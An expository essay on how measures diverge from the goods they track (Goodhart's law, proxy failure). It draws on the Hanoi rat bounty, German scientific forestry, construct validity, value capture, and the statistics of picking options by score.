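# How simplified measures come to misfit the goods they stand for

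## What does it mean for a measure to misfit the good it stands for?

Schools use test scores to track learning, and governments use national income to track prosperity. People usually rely on such measures because the thing they value is hard to observe or compare. Proxy failure is the partial or complete divergence between the measure and the valued thing when people or systems pursue the measure. Economists, psychologists, anthropologists, biologists and computer scientists have all described it, under many names, of which Goodhart's law is probably the best known.

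Suppose someone wants to be healthier and buys a step counter. Health is the good, the thing the buyer values. The daily total is a simplified representation of it, a number that records one feature of an active life and nothing about sleep, diet or strength. *Lessons Learned from the History of Social Indicators* defines an indicator in much the same way, as statistics that serve as "a proxy or metaphor" for what nobody can measure directly. The total becomes a proxy in the sense used here once the wearer uses it to guide their behavior, taking the stairs or the long way home to raise it. There is a misfit wherever an action can raise the count without improving health, or improve health without raising the count. Attaching the counter to a dog's collar does the first, and swimming for an hour does the second.

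Complaints about measures often run together three situations that are worth keeping separate.

The step count was incomplete from the start, before anyone had tried to raise it, because it left out swimming. This incompleteness need not do harm. A thermometer records very little about an illness, but doctors still find it useful.

The link between steps and health can also weaken with use. If an employer whose staff already wear step counters starts paying a bonus for high totals, some staff may walk more, while others may find easier ways to raise the number. A high total is then weaker evidence of an active life than it was before the bonus, even though the counter works exactly as before. This growth of the misfit over time or with use is called drift.

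Finally, the wearer may begin to value steps instead of health. They might feel that a day of swimming "didn't count", or pace the hallway at midnight on a sore knee to reach a round number. Philosophers call this value capture, and *goodhart as epistemologist* gives the example of people who stop caring about learning and start caring about grades. This can happen without bonuses or cheating, even while steps track health as well as they ever did.

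Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others. A critic who shows that a test omits creativity has not shown that teachers have narrowed their lessons, let alone forgotten what lessons are for. But drift depends on incompleteness, because if a measure captured everything that mattered, nobody could raise the score without serving the good.

### The Hanoi rat bounty

In *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024) propose four terms for describing such cases across fields. A regulator is any entity that pursues an apparent goal by giving feedback. The goal is the state of the system that the regulator tries to establish. Agents are the people, processes or things that the regulator rewards or selects. The proxy is something each agent produces or displays that the regulator treats as a sign of how far the goal has been met.

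Their opening case comes from Hanoi in 1902. French colonial officials feared bubonic plague, which researchers had recently traced to the fleas on rats. Brown rats had arrived by ship and train, settled in the new sewers of the French Quarter, and were climbing out of the toilets, as the historian Michael Vann recounts in Franceschini's *The Great Hanoi Rat Hunt*. The sewer workers refused to hunt them and went on strike. The city offered a bounty for dead rats, received heaps of corpses, and switched to paying about a cent for each tail.

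Vann found the episode in a file of daily tallies that ran from April to July. They began at a few hundred dead rats a day, commonly reached 7,000 to 14,000, and on one day passed 20,000. By the count, the campaign was going very well. After about three months, officials noticed live rats without tails outside the city. People were cutting off the tails and releasing the animals so that they could breed. Investigators then found rat farms in suburban villages and a smuggling trade that brought rats to Hanoi from all over Tonkin, in northern Vietnam. The file contained no explanation of the numbers, so Vann had to work the story out from memoirs, medical records and other archives, as he describes in Gilbert's *Interview with Michael G. Vann* (2018).

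In the four terms, the colonial government was the regulator and a smaller rat population was its goal. The people who brought in rats were the agents, and the corpses, later the tails, were the proxy. John and colleagues add that when the programme ended, residents released their now worthless rats and the rat population surged. Vann does not mention this ending in either interview. The case shows the misfit even without it, since breeding rats for their tails increases the number of both tails and rats.

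Officials wanted fewer rats in order to prevent plague, so even an accurate count of dead rats would have measured what they cared about only indirectly. Vann reports that they eventually judged quarantine and burning sick people's belongings to be more effective, though these measures angered the population.

The same vocabulary applies to cases without officials or cheats. The last row of the table extends it to the step counter, following John and colleagues' account of the brain, in which plans and habits are agents that compete for time and attention.

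| Case | Regulator | Goal | Agents | Proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanoi, 1902 | Colonial government | Fewer rats | People delivering rats | Corpses, then tails |
| Schooling | Government and funders | Knowledge and skills | Teachers and schools | Test scores |
| Peafowl courtship | Peahens | Fit offspring | Peacocks | Plumage |
| Step counting | The wearer, as planner | Health | Competing daily habits | Step total |

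Calling offspring fitness a peahen's goal means only that she chooses as if she were pursuing it, whether or not she has it in mind.

John and colleagues argue that there is pressure towards proxy failure when feedback depends on the proxy and the system is complex enough to contain ways of raising the proxy that are partly independent of the goal. With the step counter, a brisk walk raises both steps and health, a swim improves only health, and shaking the device raises only steps. A reward for steps is meant to encourage walking, but it also encourages shaking the device, which is easier, and perhaps discourages swimming. In Hanoi, the easier way to raise the proxy was to breed rats, which worked directly against the goal.

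John and colleagues expect more complex systems to contain more of these shortcuts, though they concede that this hypothesis has not been rigorously tested. The pressure also does not always undermine a measure completely. They chose the word "failure" by analogy with "market failure", which economists also use for partial shortfalls, and they point to biological signals that animals cannot fake because the signals depend directly on the qualities they indicate.

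### Campbell, Goodhart and Strathern

Most discussion of the subject goes back to three sentences, which many writers treat as a single law. John and colleagues, for instance, give Strathern's wording under Goodhart's name.

Charles Goodhart, a British economist who worked for many years at the Bank of England, said at a conference in Sydney in July 1975 that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". The Reserve Bank of Australia published the conference papers the following year. *Goodhart's law* (2018), apparently his own encyclopedia entry reposted online, explains that in the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the quantity of money as a step towards controlling inflation. Each bank tended to choose, from several definitions of that quantity, the one that had so far moved most steadily with national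 income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown seemed most extreme for the quantities the banks had chosen. The oil shock and other disturbances could explain some general decline, but not obviously that pattern.

Goodhart describes the remark as a humorous, throwaway line that rested on limited observation. His caution is fair because part of any outstanding record is luck, so a bank that picks the steadiest past relationship should expect some disappointment even if it never tries to control anything. Much later, *Goodhart's law and machine learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) treated the idea formally, modeling a prediction rule that analysts fit to clean data and then apply to people who can manipulate the inputs at a cost.

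The American psychologist Donald Campbell was writing in the same decade about how governments evaluate social programmes. He argued that the more a society uses a quantitative indicator for its decisions, the more "corruption pressures" bear on the indicator, and the more apt it becomes "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". One of his examples was the police clearance rate, the proportion of crimes solved. A department under pressure could make its rate misleading by not recording complaints until it had solved them. The pressure could also distort justice itself. Campbell cited research by Jerome Skolnick, who found that a burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to more unsolved burglaries, probably including some he had not committed. Campbell admitted that most of his evidence was anecdotal.

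In *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper on audit in British universities, the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the version that people now quote: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." She was building on Keith Hoskin, who had published a very similar sentence a year earlier in a study of accountability. Her example is the upper second-class degree. The more everyone expects to get one, the less it distinguishes one student from another.

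Goodhart, Strathern and Campbell disagree, in effect, about what fails. For Goodhart it is a relationship between two quantities, and his sentence leaves open whether anyone is worse off. For Strathern it is the usefulness of the measure as a measure, which her wording treats as all or nothing. Campbell treats failure as a matter of degree and includes harm to the activity that the indicator was supposed to monitor. Strathern's example of university results shows that a measure can fail in her sense without such harm. If nearly every student earns an upper second, the result is of little use to an employer, whether the students have learned less than their predecessors or more.

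Strathern's sentence is also too strong if taken literally. John and colleagues note that some proxies stay informative even while agents inflate them, as when all grades rise but the better students still get the higher ones. Pursuing a proxy is not always a mistake either. Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi, in *On the strength of Goodhart's law*, describe recent attempts to distinguish formally between cases where optimising a proxy helps the intended goal and those where it does harm.

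### Correlation, optimisation pressure and discrepancy

Two quantities correlate when they tend to rise and fall together across a set of cases. If people with high step counts are generally healthier than people with low ones, steps and health correlate in that group. The correlation describes the group at the time the data were collected and does not explain why the two go together. Walking may improve health, illness may keep people at home, and free time may give people both more walks and more sleep. A person who deliberately adds steps will get the benefit the pattern suggests only to the extent that walking itself causes it. *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions* defines a Goodhart failure as a case where someone sees a relationship between two variables, changes one on purpose, and finds that the other does not move as the old pattern led them to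 expect.

Optimisation pressure is the strength with which people or processes select or adjust options to raise the proxy. A wearer who glances at the count in the evening applies very little. One whose bonus depends on it applies more, and a contest among thousands of employees applies even more, because one of them is likely to find any trick that exists. The pressure need not be intentional. Natural selection puts pressure on plumage, and a search by trial and error will also find the easiest way to produce a high score if it runs for long enough. The same measure can help at one level of pressure and hurt at another. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, reserve the term "overoptimization" for cases where a metric could improve a system but is used so heavily that further optimisation is ineffective or harmful.

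Discrepancy is the proxy's value minus the good's value for a particular option, once both are on one scale. Take some invented figures, with steps and health benefit each scored from 0 to 100:

| Activity | Step score | Health score | Discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brisk walk | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Swim | 0 | 70 | −70 |
| Counter on the dog | 80 | 0 | +80 |

Whoever chooses by steps chooses the dog. The definition can be turned round to read

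proxy = good + discrepancy,

so an option can reach a high score by being good, by having a large positive discrepancy, or by some mixture, and the score alone does not reveal which. A discrepancy that is the same for every option is harmless. If a faulty counter adds 10 points to everything, the ranking stays as it was and so does the choice. The trouble comes from discrepancies that vary between the options on offer.

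Because a correlation describes a whole collection of options, it can be strong even when the discrepancy for a single option is large. Across a thousand ordinary days of walking and sitting, steps and health may correlate strongly. Adding one day when the dog wears the step counter will hardly change the correlation, but that day will still rank at or near the top by step count.

### A good apart from the measure

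All of this assumes that the measure stands for a good distinct from itself. Some people have denied this when it suited them. Campbell recounts a school experiment in Texarkana, in the United States, that paid outside contractors according to pupils' gains on an achievement test. The contractors were found to be teaching the answers to items on the final test. They replied that the agreed goal was, by definition, a higher score on that test. If they were right, the measure fit the goal and the contractors had succeeded.

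Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy made a more respectable version of the same move in economics in 1988, when they argued that because addicts take drugs, drug-taking by definition reflects their preferences. John and colleagues, who treat addiction as a case in which the brain's reward signals misrepresent what is good for the person, object that this definition rules out failure by assumption. They acknowledge that economists still dispute the matter. Anyone who says that people's choices depart from their real preferences has to say how to identify the real ones, and opponents of "nudging", or steering people towards supposedly better choices, doubt that outsiders can.

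John and colleagues require only that we not automatically equate what people choose with what they have reason to want. Their account applies equally whether the goal is biological fitness, utility or wellbeing. It does not depend on a complete theory of health or a numerical measure of it, and they take no position on whether values exist independently of human beings.

A rough ordering of better and worse is often enough to show that a measure misfits the good it stands for. Almost anyone would agree that taking a brisk walk does more for a dog owner's health than putting their step counter on the dog, but the step count ranks the two the other way round. This one reversal establishes a misfit, and people can agree on it even if they disagree about whether swimming is better than cycling.

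Other claims about misfit require more than an ordering. Saying how large a discrepancy is requires a common scale, and saying that a misfit has grown requires a fixed standard. If doctors revise their idea of health between two surveys, a widening gap between step counts and health may come from the revision. People may also dispute the ordering itself. John and colleagues accept that the goals of science, healthcare and markets are hard to define and may amount to a social agreement that keeps changing. Suppose a critic says that school tests misfit education because they neglect citizenship, and an official replies that teaching citizenship was never the school's job. Better data about the tests will not settle their dispute, because they disagree about what education is for.

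## Why are measures simpler than goods, and what does the simplification remove?

People who agree completely about what education is for will still measure only a small part of it. Carelessness and cost explain some of the gap, but even a careful, well-funded official would have to leave most things out. John and colleagues trace this to three limits that every regulator faces: it can observe only some things, cannot fully predict the future, and has to choose between options.

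### Observation, prediction and ranking

Officials in Hanoi could not count the living rats in the sewers, so they counted dead ones. John and colleagues point out that even a continuous census of the living rats would not have been enough, because the city wanted to reward individuals. If it had paid every resident whenever the rat population fell, each resident would have done best to leave the hunting to the neighbours. Officials needed something they could credit to one person, which was possible with a dead rat but not with a fall in the rat population.

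Much of an action's value lies in its later effects, so to design a perfect measure, a regulator would have to predict the consequences of everything an agent might do. John and colleagues compare such a regulator to Laplace's demon, an imaginary intelligence that can calculate the whole future from the present state of the world. The officials who began paying for rat tails apparently did not foresee that people would release the tailless rats to breed. Paying for whole corpses again would have stopped this, but rat farming would still have been profitable.

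The argument from choice is more doubtful. John and colleagues conclude that consistent choice implies a single scale. Someone who consistently picks the better of any two options must rank them, so that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Anyone can then number the options, with higher numbers for better ones.

This is correct for any finite set of options that the chooser can fully compare, but it shows less than it seems to. Someone choosing between three flats may weigh light, noise and rent together and decide that the one by the park is best and the cheap one worst. An economist can then label the flats 3, 2 and 1. The labels played no part in the decision, so they cannot have simplified it. John and colleagues allow for this when they say the scale may be only implicit in a set of choices, for researchers to infer afterwards.

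They also concede that some goals do not fit on one scale, and cite the economist Kenneth Arrow's work on collective choice. This can happen, for example, when a three-member committee decides what to build.

| Member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Library | Pool | Park |
| B | Pool | Park | Library |
| C | Park | Library | Pool |

Two of a committee's three members prefer the library to the pool, two prefer the pool to the park, and two prefer the park to the library. No set of numbers can represent these majority preferences, because the library's number would have to be higher than itself. The committee can still decide by bargaining or drawing lots.

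A choice need not rest on an explicit score. The pressure to use one comes mainly from having to make many comparable decisions and defend them to other people. Nguyen (2024), in *Value Capture*, gives the example of student grades. A teacher can comment separately on a student's clarity, originality and argument, and can give a future nurse different advice from a future lawyer, all without an overall rating. But an admissions officer with a long spreadsheet of applicants wants a column to sort by. Nguyen cites a history of American grading by Jack Schneider and Ethan Hutt, who found that early grading systems differed from school to school and had few consequences. Administrators and employers pushed for standard grades because they needed to compare students they had never met.

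### The hide and the acre

The historian Theodore Porter examined this need to inform strangers in *Trust in Numbers* (1995). A written description can be subtle, but readers usually need a lot of shared background to interpret it. On Nguyen's account of Porter, quantification removes what depends on context and keeps what stays the same from place to place. Because the result doesn't depend on context, people with little in common can send it to one another, understand it and add it up.

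Porter's argument applies neatly to two old measures of land. A hide was the amount of land needed to support an average English family. An acre is a fixed area. Suppose a king wants to reward two soldiers equally, one with land in a fertile valley and the other on a dry upland. With some invented figures, he could divide the same 250 acres in either of two ways:

| Location | Land one family needs | Share if each gets one hide | Share if each gets equal acres | Families the equal-acre share supports |
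|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valley | 50 acres | 50 acres | 125 acres | 2.5 |
| Upland | 200 acres | 200 acres | 125 acres | About 0.6 |

Equal hides feed both soldiers' families. If each soldier instead gets 125 acres, the average the two families need, one becomes rich and the other is short of food.

The king's clerks would still have good reason to prefer acres. A surveyor from anywhere can check that a field is 125 acres, but to check that it is one hide, he would have to know the soil, the weather, the movements of game and the needs of local families. The upland soldier also has a motive to describe his land as worse than it is, and a clerk in the capital could not easily contradict him. Hides work when the people who know the land also administer it. Porter argues that a shift to central government therefore brings a shift to measures like the acre.

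The political scientist James Scott collected many more local measures in *Seeing Like a State* (1998). French farmers described a field by the days of work it required, small farmers in Ireland spoke of a "farm of one cow", and people elsewhere measured land by the seed needed to sow it. These measures were simplifications too. The quantity of seed, for example, gives a fair idea of how productive a field is but little idea of how hard it is to work. Farmers had simplified the land so they could farm it, not to tax it as officials did.

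An average can hide variation in yield, which can matter as much as soil quality. Scott imagines a farmer who reports that a plot yields between four and seven baskets of rice. A statistician might replace this with a ten-year average of 5.6. The average looks more precise, but a family living close to hunger needs to know that in some years the plot yields only four baskets.

Local measures also had serious faults. In eighteenth-century France, a *pinte* was 0.93 litres in Paris and 3.33 litres in Précy-sous-Thil. A lord who could not openly raise peasants' dues could exploit such variety to get the same result, for instance by lending grain in small baskets and collecting repayment in large ones. A standard basket would have made this harder, so standardisation could protect peasants as well as serve distant officials.

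### Scientific forestry

Scott calls information legible when it is in a standard form that a distant institution can read and compare. His best-known case is German forestry. In the late eighteenth century, officials in Prussia and Saxony feared a wood shortage, which could reduce the crown's revenue and drive peasants to steal firewood. Foresters had traditionally divided a crown forest into roughly equal plots, one for each year of the trees' growth cycle, and cut one plot a year. But the plots held very different amounts of valuable timber, so income was hard to plan.

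Between about 1765 and 1800, foresters developed ways to measure the wood itself. Johann Gottlieb Beckmann had assistants walk abreast through a surveyed plot, carrying nails in five colours for five sizes of tree, and mark every tree with the matching nail. Each assistant started with a known number of nails, so he could work out how many trees of each size the plot contained by subtracting the nails left over. Mathematicians then calculated the saleable timber in a standard tree of each size, and foresters drew up tables for estimating the stock, growth and yield of a whole forest.

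The tables left out the leaves people fed to cattle, the bark they used for medicine and tanning, and the forest's birds and insects. Scott does not treat this as a mistake in itself. Officials had no reason to describe everything in a forest, and they could survey the whole forest only by ignoring most of what was in it.

The larger change came when foresters began to remake forests to suit the tables. They cleared the underbrush and planted trees of the same age, often of a single species, in straight rows, so that real trees came to resemble the standard one. Norway spruce, which was hardy, fast-growing and valuable, became the favourite.

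Peasants lost grazing, food and medicines when the mixed forest disappeared. The method was a great success for timber at first, and foresters around the world copied it. A crop of trees might take eighty years to mature, so few people who planted one could have lived to see how the next one grew. Scott says the damage to timber production became obvious only with the second crop of conifers, about a century after the change. He quotes an estimate that production fell by 20 to 30 percent over two or three generations of pure spruce.

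According to Scott, the first spruces had been living off soil that the old forest had built up. Foresters had removed the dead wood and undergrowth that helped renew that soil, along with the habitat of many animals. Uniform stands were also more vulnerable to storms and were an ideal home for pests that specialise in spruce. If this is right, the tables left out features of the forest that had been sustaining the one feature they recorded.

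The evidence on yields is more mixed than this account suggests. Evans, in *Sustainability of Productivity in Successive Rotations*, reviewed measurements of successive tree crops from many countries. Wiedemann's classic 1923 study found that later crops of spruce in Saxony had dropped two quality classes in 8 percent of plantations. This suggests that severe decline was far from universal, though it is consistent with Scott's figure, which describes the size of the decline where it occurred. Evans attributes the decline mainly to planting spruce on unsuitable sites. He adds that young spruce in Saxony and Thuringia now grow more vigorously than equivalent stands did 50 or 100 years ago.

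Faster growth does not prove the soil is unharmed. In *Changes of Tree and Stand Growth*, Pretzsch, del Río and colleagues attribute long-term growth trends in Europe to climate change and deposition (the settling of substances from the air) rather than to forest management. Extra nitrogen from the air could therefore hide a decline in the soil, a possibility Evans also raises.

Results from other continents suggest that growing one species need not reduce yields, at least over the few crops measured so far. Evans measured the same plots in an intensively managed pine monoculture in Swaziland for 32 years and found no general decline over three crops. In most of South Australia's state forests, second crops of pine yielded on average 30 percent less than the first. Researchers traced the fall mainly to weeds and to harvesting methods that destroyed organic matter. Once foresters corrected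 these problems and planted better stock, later crops grew substantially better than the first. Scott was probably too pessimistic about single-species forests, but the Australian case supports his more general point, because foresters there lost timber by neglecting other parts of the forest.

Recent losses of German spruce are hard to interpret for similar reasons. Timber-Online's *The future of the German spruce* (2025) reports that the country's spruce stock fell by 17 percent between 2012 and 2022, and links the decline to the climate. The stock of pine, the other main tree in the uniform forests Scott describes, rose over the same decade.

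Scott's version can also make foresters seem less aware of the risks than they were. In the 1880s, some German foresters were already warning about disease and impoverished soil in single-species stands. In the 1920s, the Swedish forest scientist Henrik Hesselman, who also wanted to raise timber yields, argued for mixed stands and for methods suited to the soil of each site. Similarly, Uekoetter (2011), in *The Magic of One*, describes how monoculture became dominant in German agriculture despite considerable doubts among farmers, advisers and scientists. People can know what a simplification leaves out and adopt it anyway. Scott himself reports that the profits from the first spruce crop were so large that few foresters tried to return to mixed forest.

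He also says that he is using forestry as a metaphor, and that no real forest ever fully matched the plan because storms, pests and peasants kept interfering. The dispute about yields concerns only timber, the one thing the tables were designed to track. The peasants' losses did not depend on whether the second crop of spruce grew well.

### Construct validity

Psychologists who design tests have more exact terms for these faults. Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures the concept it is said to measure. The American psychologist Samuel Messick distinguished two main threats to it. Construct underrepresentation means that the measure leaves out part of the concept, and construct-irrelevant variance means that scores vary with something outside it.

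A mathematics exam made up of long word problems can have both faults. If it never asks pupils to construct a proof or judge whether an answer is plausible, it underrepresents mathematics. It also rewards fast reading. A pupil who is still learning English may understand ratios but lose marks on a paragraph about train timetables. Unlike the effect of a headache on the day, this disadvantage will not average out over several exams. Every year, a school with many such pupils will look worse at mathematics than it is.

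Correcting one fault can make the other worse. If the examiners add a written proof, the exam covers more of mathematics but also gives more weight to language. If they replace the word problems with bare equations, slow readers do better, but the exam no longer tests whether pupils can recognise which mathematics a situation requires.

Examiners can look for these faults because they broadly agree about what mathematics includes. There is much less agreement about what wellbeing includes. Researchers often validate a wellbeing questionnaire by checking that its scores correlate as expected with other questionnaires and with things such as health or income. In *Is Construct Validation Valid?* (2016), the philosophers Anna Alexandrova and Daniel Haybron objected that this practice tends to avoid the question of what wellbeing is. Scores on two questionnaires may correlate closely even if both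 omit the same part of wellbeing.

In *A Philosophy for the Science of Well-Being* (2017), Alexandrova also doubts that one theory of wellbeing can serve every purpose. For example, a question about satisfaction with life as a whole may suit a retired teacher but makes little sense for a four-year-old. If wellbeing depends on context in this way, researchers who want to compare very different people on one scale must either pick an account that suits some of them better than others or measure only what they all have in common.

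The makers of a measure can explain its limitations in an accompanying report, but a number is easier to pass on than a warning. Nguyen, following the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry, gives the example of the United Nations' Human Development Index, which ranks countries by quality of life. The committee behind the index published the ranking with a long report on how much it oversimplified, but most readers ignored the report.

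### Would a better metric solve the problem?

In discussing value capture, where people adopt an institution's metric as their own value, Nguyen argues that designing better metrics is unlikely to solve these problems. An institution, unlike a person, needs criteria that staff with different backgrounds can apply in the same way in many places. Nguyen gives the example of a rule to exercise every day until a pleasant, warm, cheerful feeling arrives. Someone who can recognise the feeling can follow this rule, but an institution could not write it into policy and expect its staff to apply it consistently. Any replacement metric would have to meet the same requirements, so it would lose the same kind of detail.

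Letting people set the metric themselves does not avoid this. Nguyen calls it value swamping when people help a large group specify its shared values and the shared version then comes to dominate their own reasoning. In Nguyen's slightly fictionalised example, a university's humanities departments campaigned to resist budget cuts, and agreed to seek a 5 percent increase in faculty positions and a 20 percent increase in the representation of people of colour. Nguyen also wanted to promote creative work and a diversity of intellectual interests, but the group had no way to track these over the years as its representatives changed. The members dropped creativity because they needed goals that many people could follow over a long time.

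Nguyen's reply is persuasive for goods that differ greatly from person to person, such as fitness, music or family life. Nguyen was miserable as a rock climber while trying to move up the standard difficulty scale, and began to flourish by looking for elegant climbs and trying to move with control. A more accurate difficulty scale would not have helped, because difficulty was the wrong goal.

The reply is less persuasive for goods that people everywhere can specify in much the same way. Lost detail matters to a decision only if it would have changed the decision, and Nguyen accepts that clear, shared targets may be worth their drawbacks for vaccination and carbon emissions.

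Sometimes designers can also put the missing detail back in a standard form. The king's surveyors could grade the soil and count one valley acre as four upland acres. Fifty valley acres would equal 200 upland acres, so the two soldiers would receive the same land as they did when it was measured in hides. A clerk could check the result against a soil map. Porter describes older Polish land measures that varied with soil quality in roughly this way. Both families could feed themselves, though the graded acre would still not account for the movements of game.

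To make such repairs, the crown has to train surveyors. Landowners will dispute their grades or bribe someone to change them, and each further correction makes the measure harder to check. Nguyen says that losing detail at scale is inevitable for people using present methods of combining information, which leaves open how much detail better methods might preserve.

Nguyen suggests a "value federalism", in which people pursue some values through large institutions, some in smaller communities and some individually, much as a federal country makes some laws nationally and others locally. This would not abolish large-scale metrics. The humanities departments could still count positions when they argue with the administration about money, and judge creativity for themselves when they decide whom to hire.

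## What happens when options are picked by their score?

When a department scores two hundred applicants for one post, the applicant at the top will probably be a little worse than their score suggests. This happens even if the scoring is fair and nobody has tried to influence it, because picking by score favours people whose scores are too high.

Selecting for a high score also selects for error in the score, which Manheim and Garrabrant call the regressional mechanism. In the extremal mechanism, selection reaches cases so unusual that the ordinary relation between score and good no longer holds. In the causal mechanism, the regulator's intervention changes that relation. In the adversarial mechanism, agents with other goals exploit the proxy, as the rat breeders of Hanoi did. Selection alone can set off the regressional and extremal mechanisms.

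### The best of 1,000 programmes

Suppose a health service runs short trials of 1,000 exercise programmes and adopts the one with the highest score. Write G for the good a programme really does, M for its trial score, and e for the error, which is the discrepancy between them:

M = G + e

We assume that the error is independent of the good, so knowing how much good a programme does doesn't help predict the error in its score. We also assume that both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1. Zero is then the average benefit, and about one programme in six does more than one unit of good.

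Now take the programmes that scored 4. Good and error come from identical curves, so neither is likelier to have supplied most of the 4, and on average each supplies 2. The expected good at any score is half the score. When the two variances differ, the fraction is

variance of G ÷ (variance of G + variance of e),

so the noisier the trial, the less good a given score implies.

The highest of 1,000 scores is about 4.6 on average, and the programme with that score has an expected good of about 2.3. The number of options compared is one measure of optimisation pressure, and the figures change with it as follows.

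| Programmes compared | Average top score | Expected good of the programme picked | Average good of the truly best programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

Picking by score helps, because a benefit of 2.3 is more than about 99 percent of the programmes offer. But the winner's score overstates its benefit by 2.3 on average, and the overstatement grows as the service compares more programmes, even though the trials are just as accurate.

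The score is also less informative among the winners. Across all programmes, its correlation with true benefit is 0.71. Among the top 1 percent of scorers, the correlation is only about 0.30, because their scores are close together while their true benefits still vary widely. A manager who studied only those programmes might wrongly conclude that the trials were nearly useless.

### Disappointment and regret

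Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that people who choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect disappointment, even if every estimate is unbiased. In their simplest example, three options are all worth 0, and each estimate has a normal error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the chosen option falls short of its estimate by 0.85 on average.

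The expected disappointment shrinks as the options become easier to tell apart. When each of the three options is one unit better than the next, it is 0.54, and the chooser finds the best one 73 percent of the time. With gaps of three units, the disappointment falls to 0.07. Smith and Winkler (2007) published these figures to correct a simulation error in the original paper, which gave 0.22 for one-unit gaps.

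Disappointment is how far the chosen option falls short of its score, while regret is how far it falls short of the best option available. *Valuing Winners* (2026) shows that the right statistical correction depends on which of the two the chooser cares about. With three worthless options, the disappointment is 0.85 but the regret is zero, because no other choice would have been better. With 1,000 exercise programmes, the disappointment is 2.3 and the regret is about 0.9.

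Smith and Winkler propose correcting each estimate with Bayesian methods, which combine it with what the chooser knew beforehand. For the exercise programmes, this means halving every score. The service would then expect a benefit of 2.3, which is what it would get on average. But the ranking would not change, so the service would still pick the same programme and have the same regret.

The adjustment changes the choice only when some scores are more reliable than others. Suppose one programme scores 4 in a small trial whose error variance is 3, and another scores 3 in a large trial whose error variance is one third. The first programme's expected good is a quarter of its score, or 1, while the second's is three quarters of its score, or 2.25. The service should therefore prefer the second, despite its lower score.

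A correction can remove the false expectation, but it cannot supply information that a noisy trial did not collect. This helps explain why Manheim and Garrabrant say that the regressional mechanism is unavoidable, while *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems in the theory of agents, suggests that it is the easiest to beat ("just use Bayes!").

People often omit even the correction. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, examined 55 papers on data-driven decisions from the journal *Management Science*. All but two used an evaluation method that overstates the benefits of the chosen policy. The usual defences, such as randomised data or sample splitting, did not prevent the overstatement, even in combination.

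A similar effect has a longer history in auctions. When many bidders estimate the value of one object, the highest bid tends to come from someone who has overestimated it. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives figures from a review of this "winner's curse". In classroom auctions of a jar worth $8.00, the average winning bid was $10.01. Groups of three or four bidders made some profit, but groups of six or seven lost money, much as the overstatement in the table grows with the number of programmes. In the 1969 sale of leases on Alaska's North Slope, the winning bids totalled $900 million and the second-highest bids $370 million. The gap suggests that the winners overpaid but does not prove it, since some firms may have had good reasons to value a lease more than their rivals did.

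*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the regressional mechanism is just the irreducible error of an imperfect measure, and not what Goodhart's law is about. This seems right as a reading of Goodhart, because he described a regularity that collapses under pressure, and the one in the trial example doesn't collapse. The expected good is half the score both before and after selection. The mechanism still matters to anyone who reports the winner's score as the benefit achieved.

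### Beyond the ordinary range

Under the extremal mechanism, a rule such as "expect half the score" stops working when scores get high enough. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two ways this can happen.

One reason a score can mislead at the extremes is that people have fitted too simple a model to ordinary cases. An example comes from *Daily steps and health outcomes in adults* (2025), a review by Ding Ding and colleagues. According to HealthDay's *7000 steps per day tied to clinically meaningful benefits in health outcomes* (2025), the review drew on 57 studies and found that the risks of death, falls and dementia decrease as daily steps increase, but that the curves bend at around 5,000 to 7,000 steps. If a researcher had data only on people who walk between 2,000 and 5,000 steps, a straight line might fit so well that a careful statistician would have little reason to reject it. Someone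 who used that line to choose a target would aim for 20,000 steps or more, and would gain much less extra health than it predicted. The review did find a straight line for deaths from cardiovascular disease, so the same method would have worked better there.

The other way is a change of regime, where the relation between the measure and the good is different at the extremes. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was built for. When the gauge reads near the top of its scale, the damage will be worse than the pattern at lower speeds suggests. The earlier data were read correctly but contain no storms of that strength.

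Both mechanisms can affect the same measure. *Embedded Agency* imagines a basketball team that drafts players on height alone. Among people of ordinary build, the tallest would probably be better than average at basketball but not the best, which is the regressional effect. But some of the tallest people on record had hormonal disorders that made walking hard. A team that searched the whole world for height might do worse than one that chose the tallest person in town.

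*Embedded Agency* compares the two mechanisms to interpolation and extrapolation, and argues that the extremal one is harder to anticipate because the system's behaviour changes sharply. The change can also be gradual, as with steps. In either case it is hard to anticipate because many different curves agree over the ordinary range and separate only beyond it. More data from the ordinary range would improve the estimate of the ordinary error but might not help to choose between the curves.

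### Light and heavy tails

Even when the error is unrelated to the good, hard selection can fail in a way that is easy to miss when errors are assumed to follow a normal curve. The result depends on the tail of the error, meaning how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. On a normal curve, this happens very fast. *When is Goodhart catastrophic* points out that a value more than 4 standard deviations above the average has less than a 1 percent chance of being more than 5 above it. Enormous errors are so rare that a very high score usually comes from a fairly large error added to a fairly large good.

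Enormous errors are less rare when the distribution has a heavy tail, and a very high score usually comes almost entirely from either the good or the error. If both follow the same heavy-tailed distribution, the expected good is still half the score, by the same symmetry as before, but the typical winner is either excellent or nearly worthless. If the error has the heavier tail, the winner is more and more likely to be nearly worthless.

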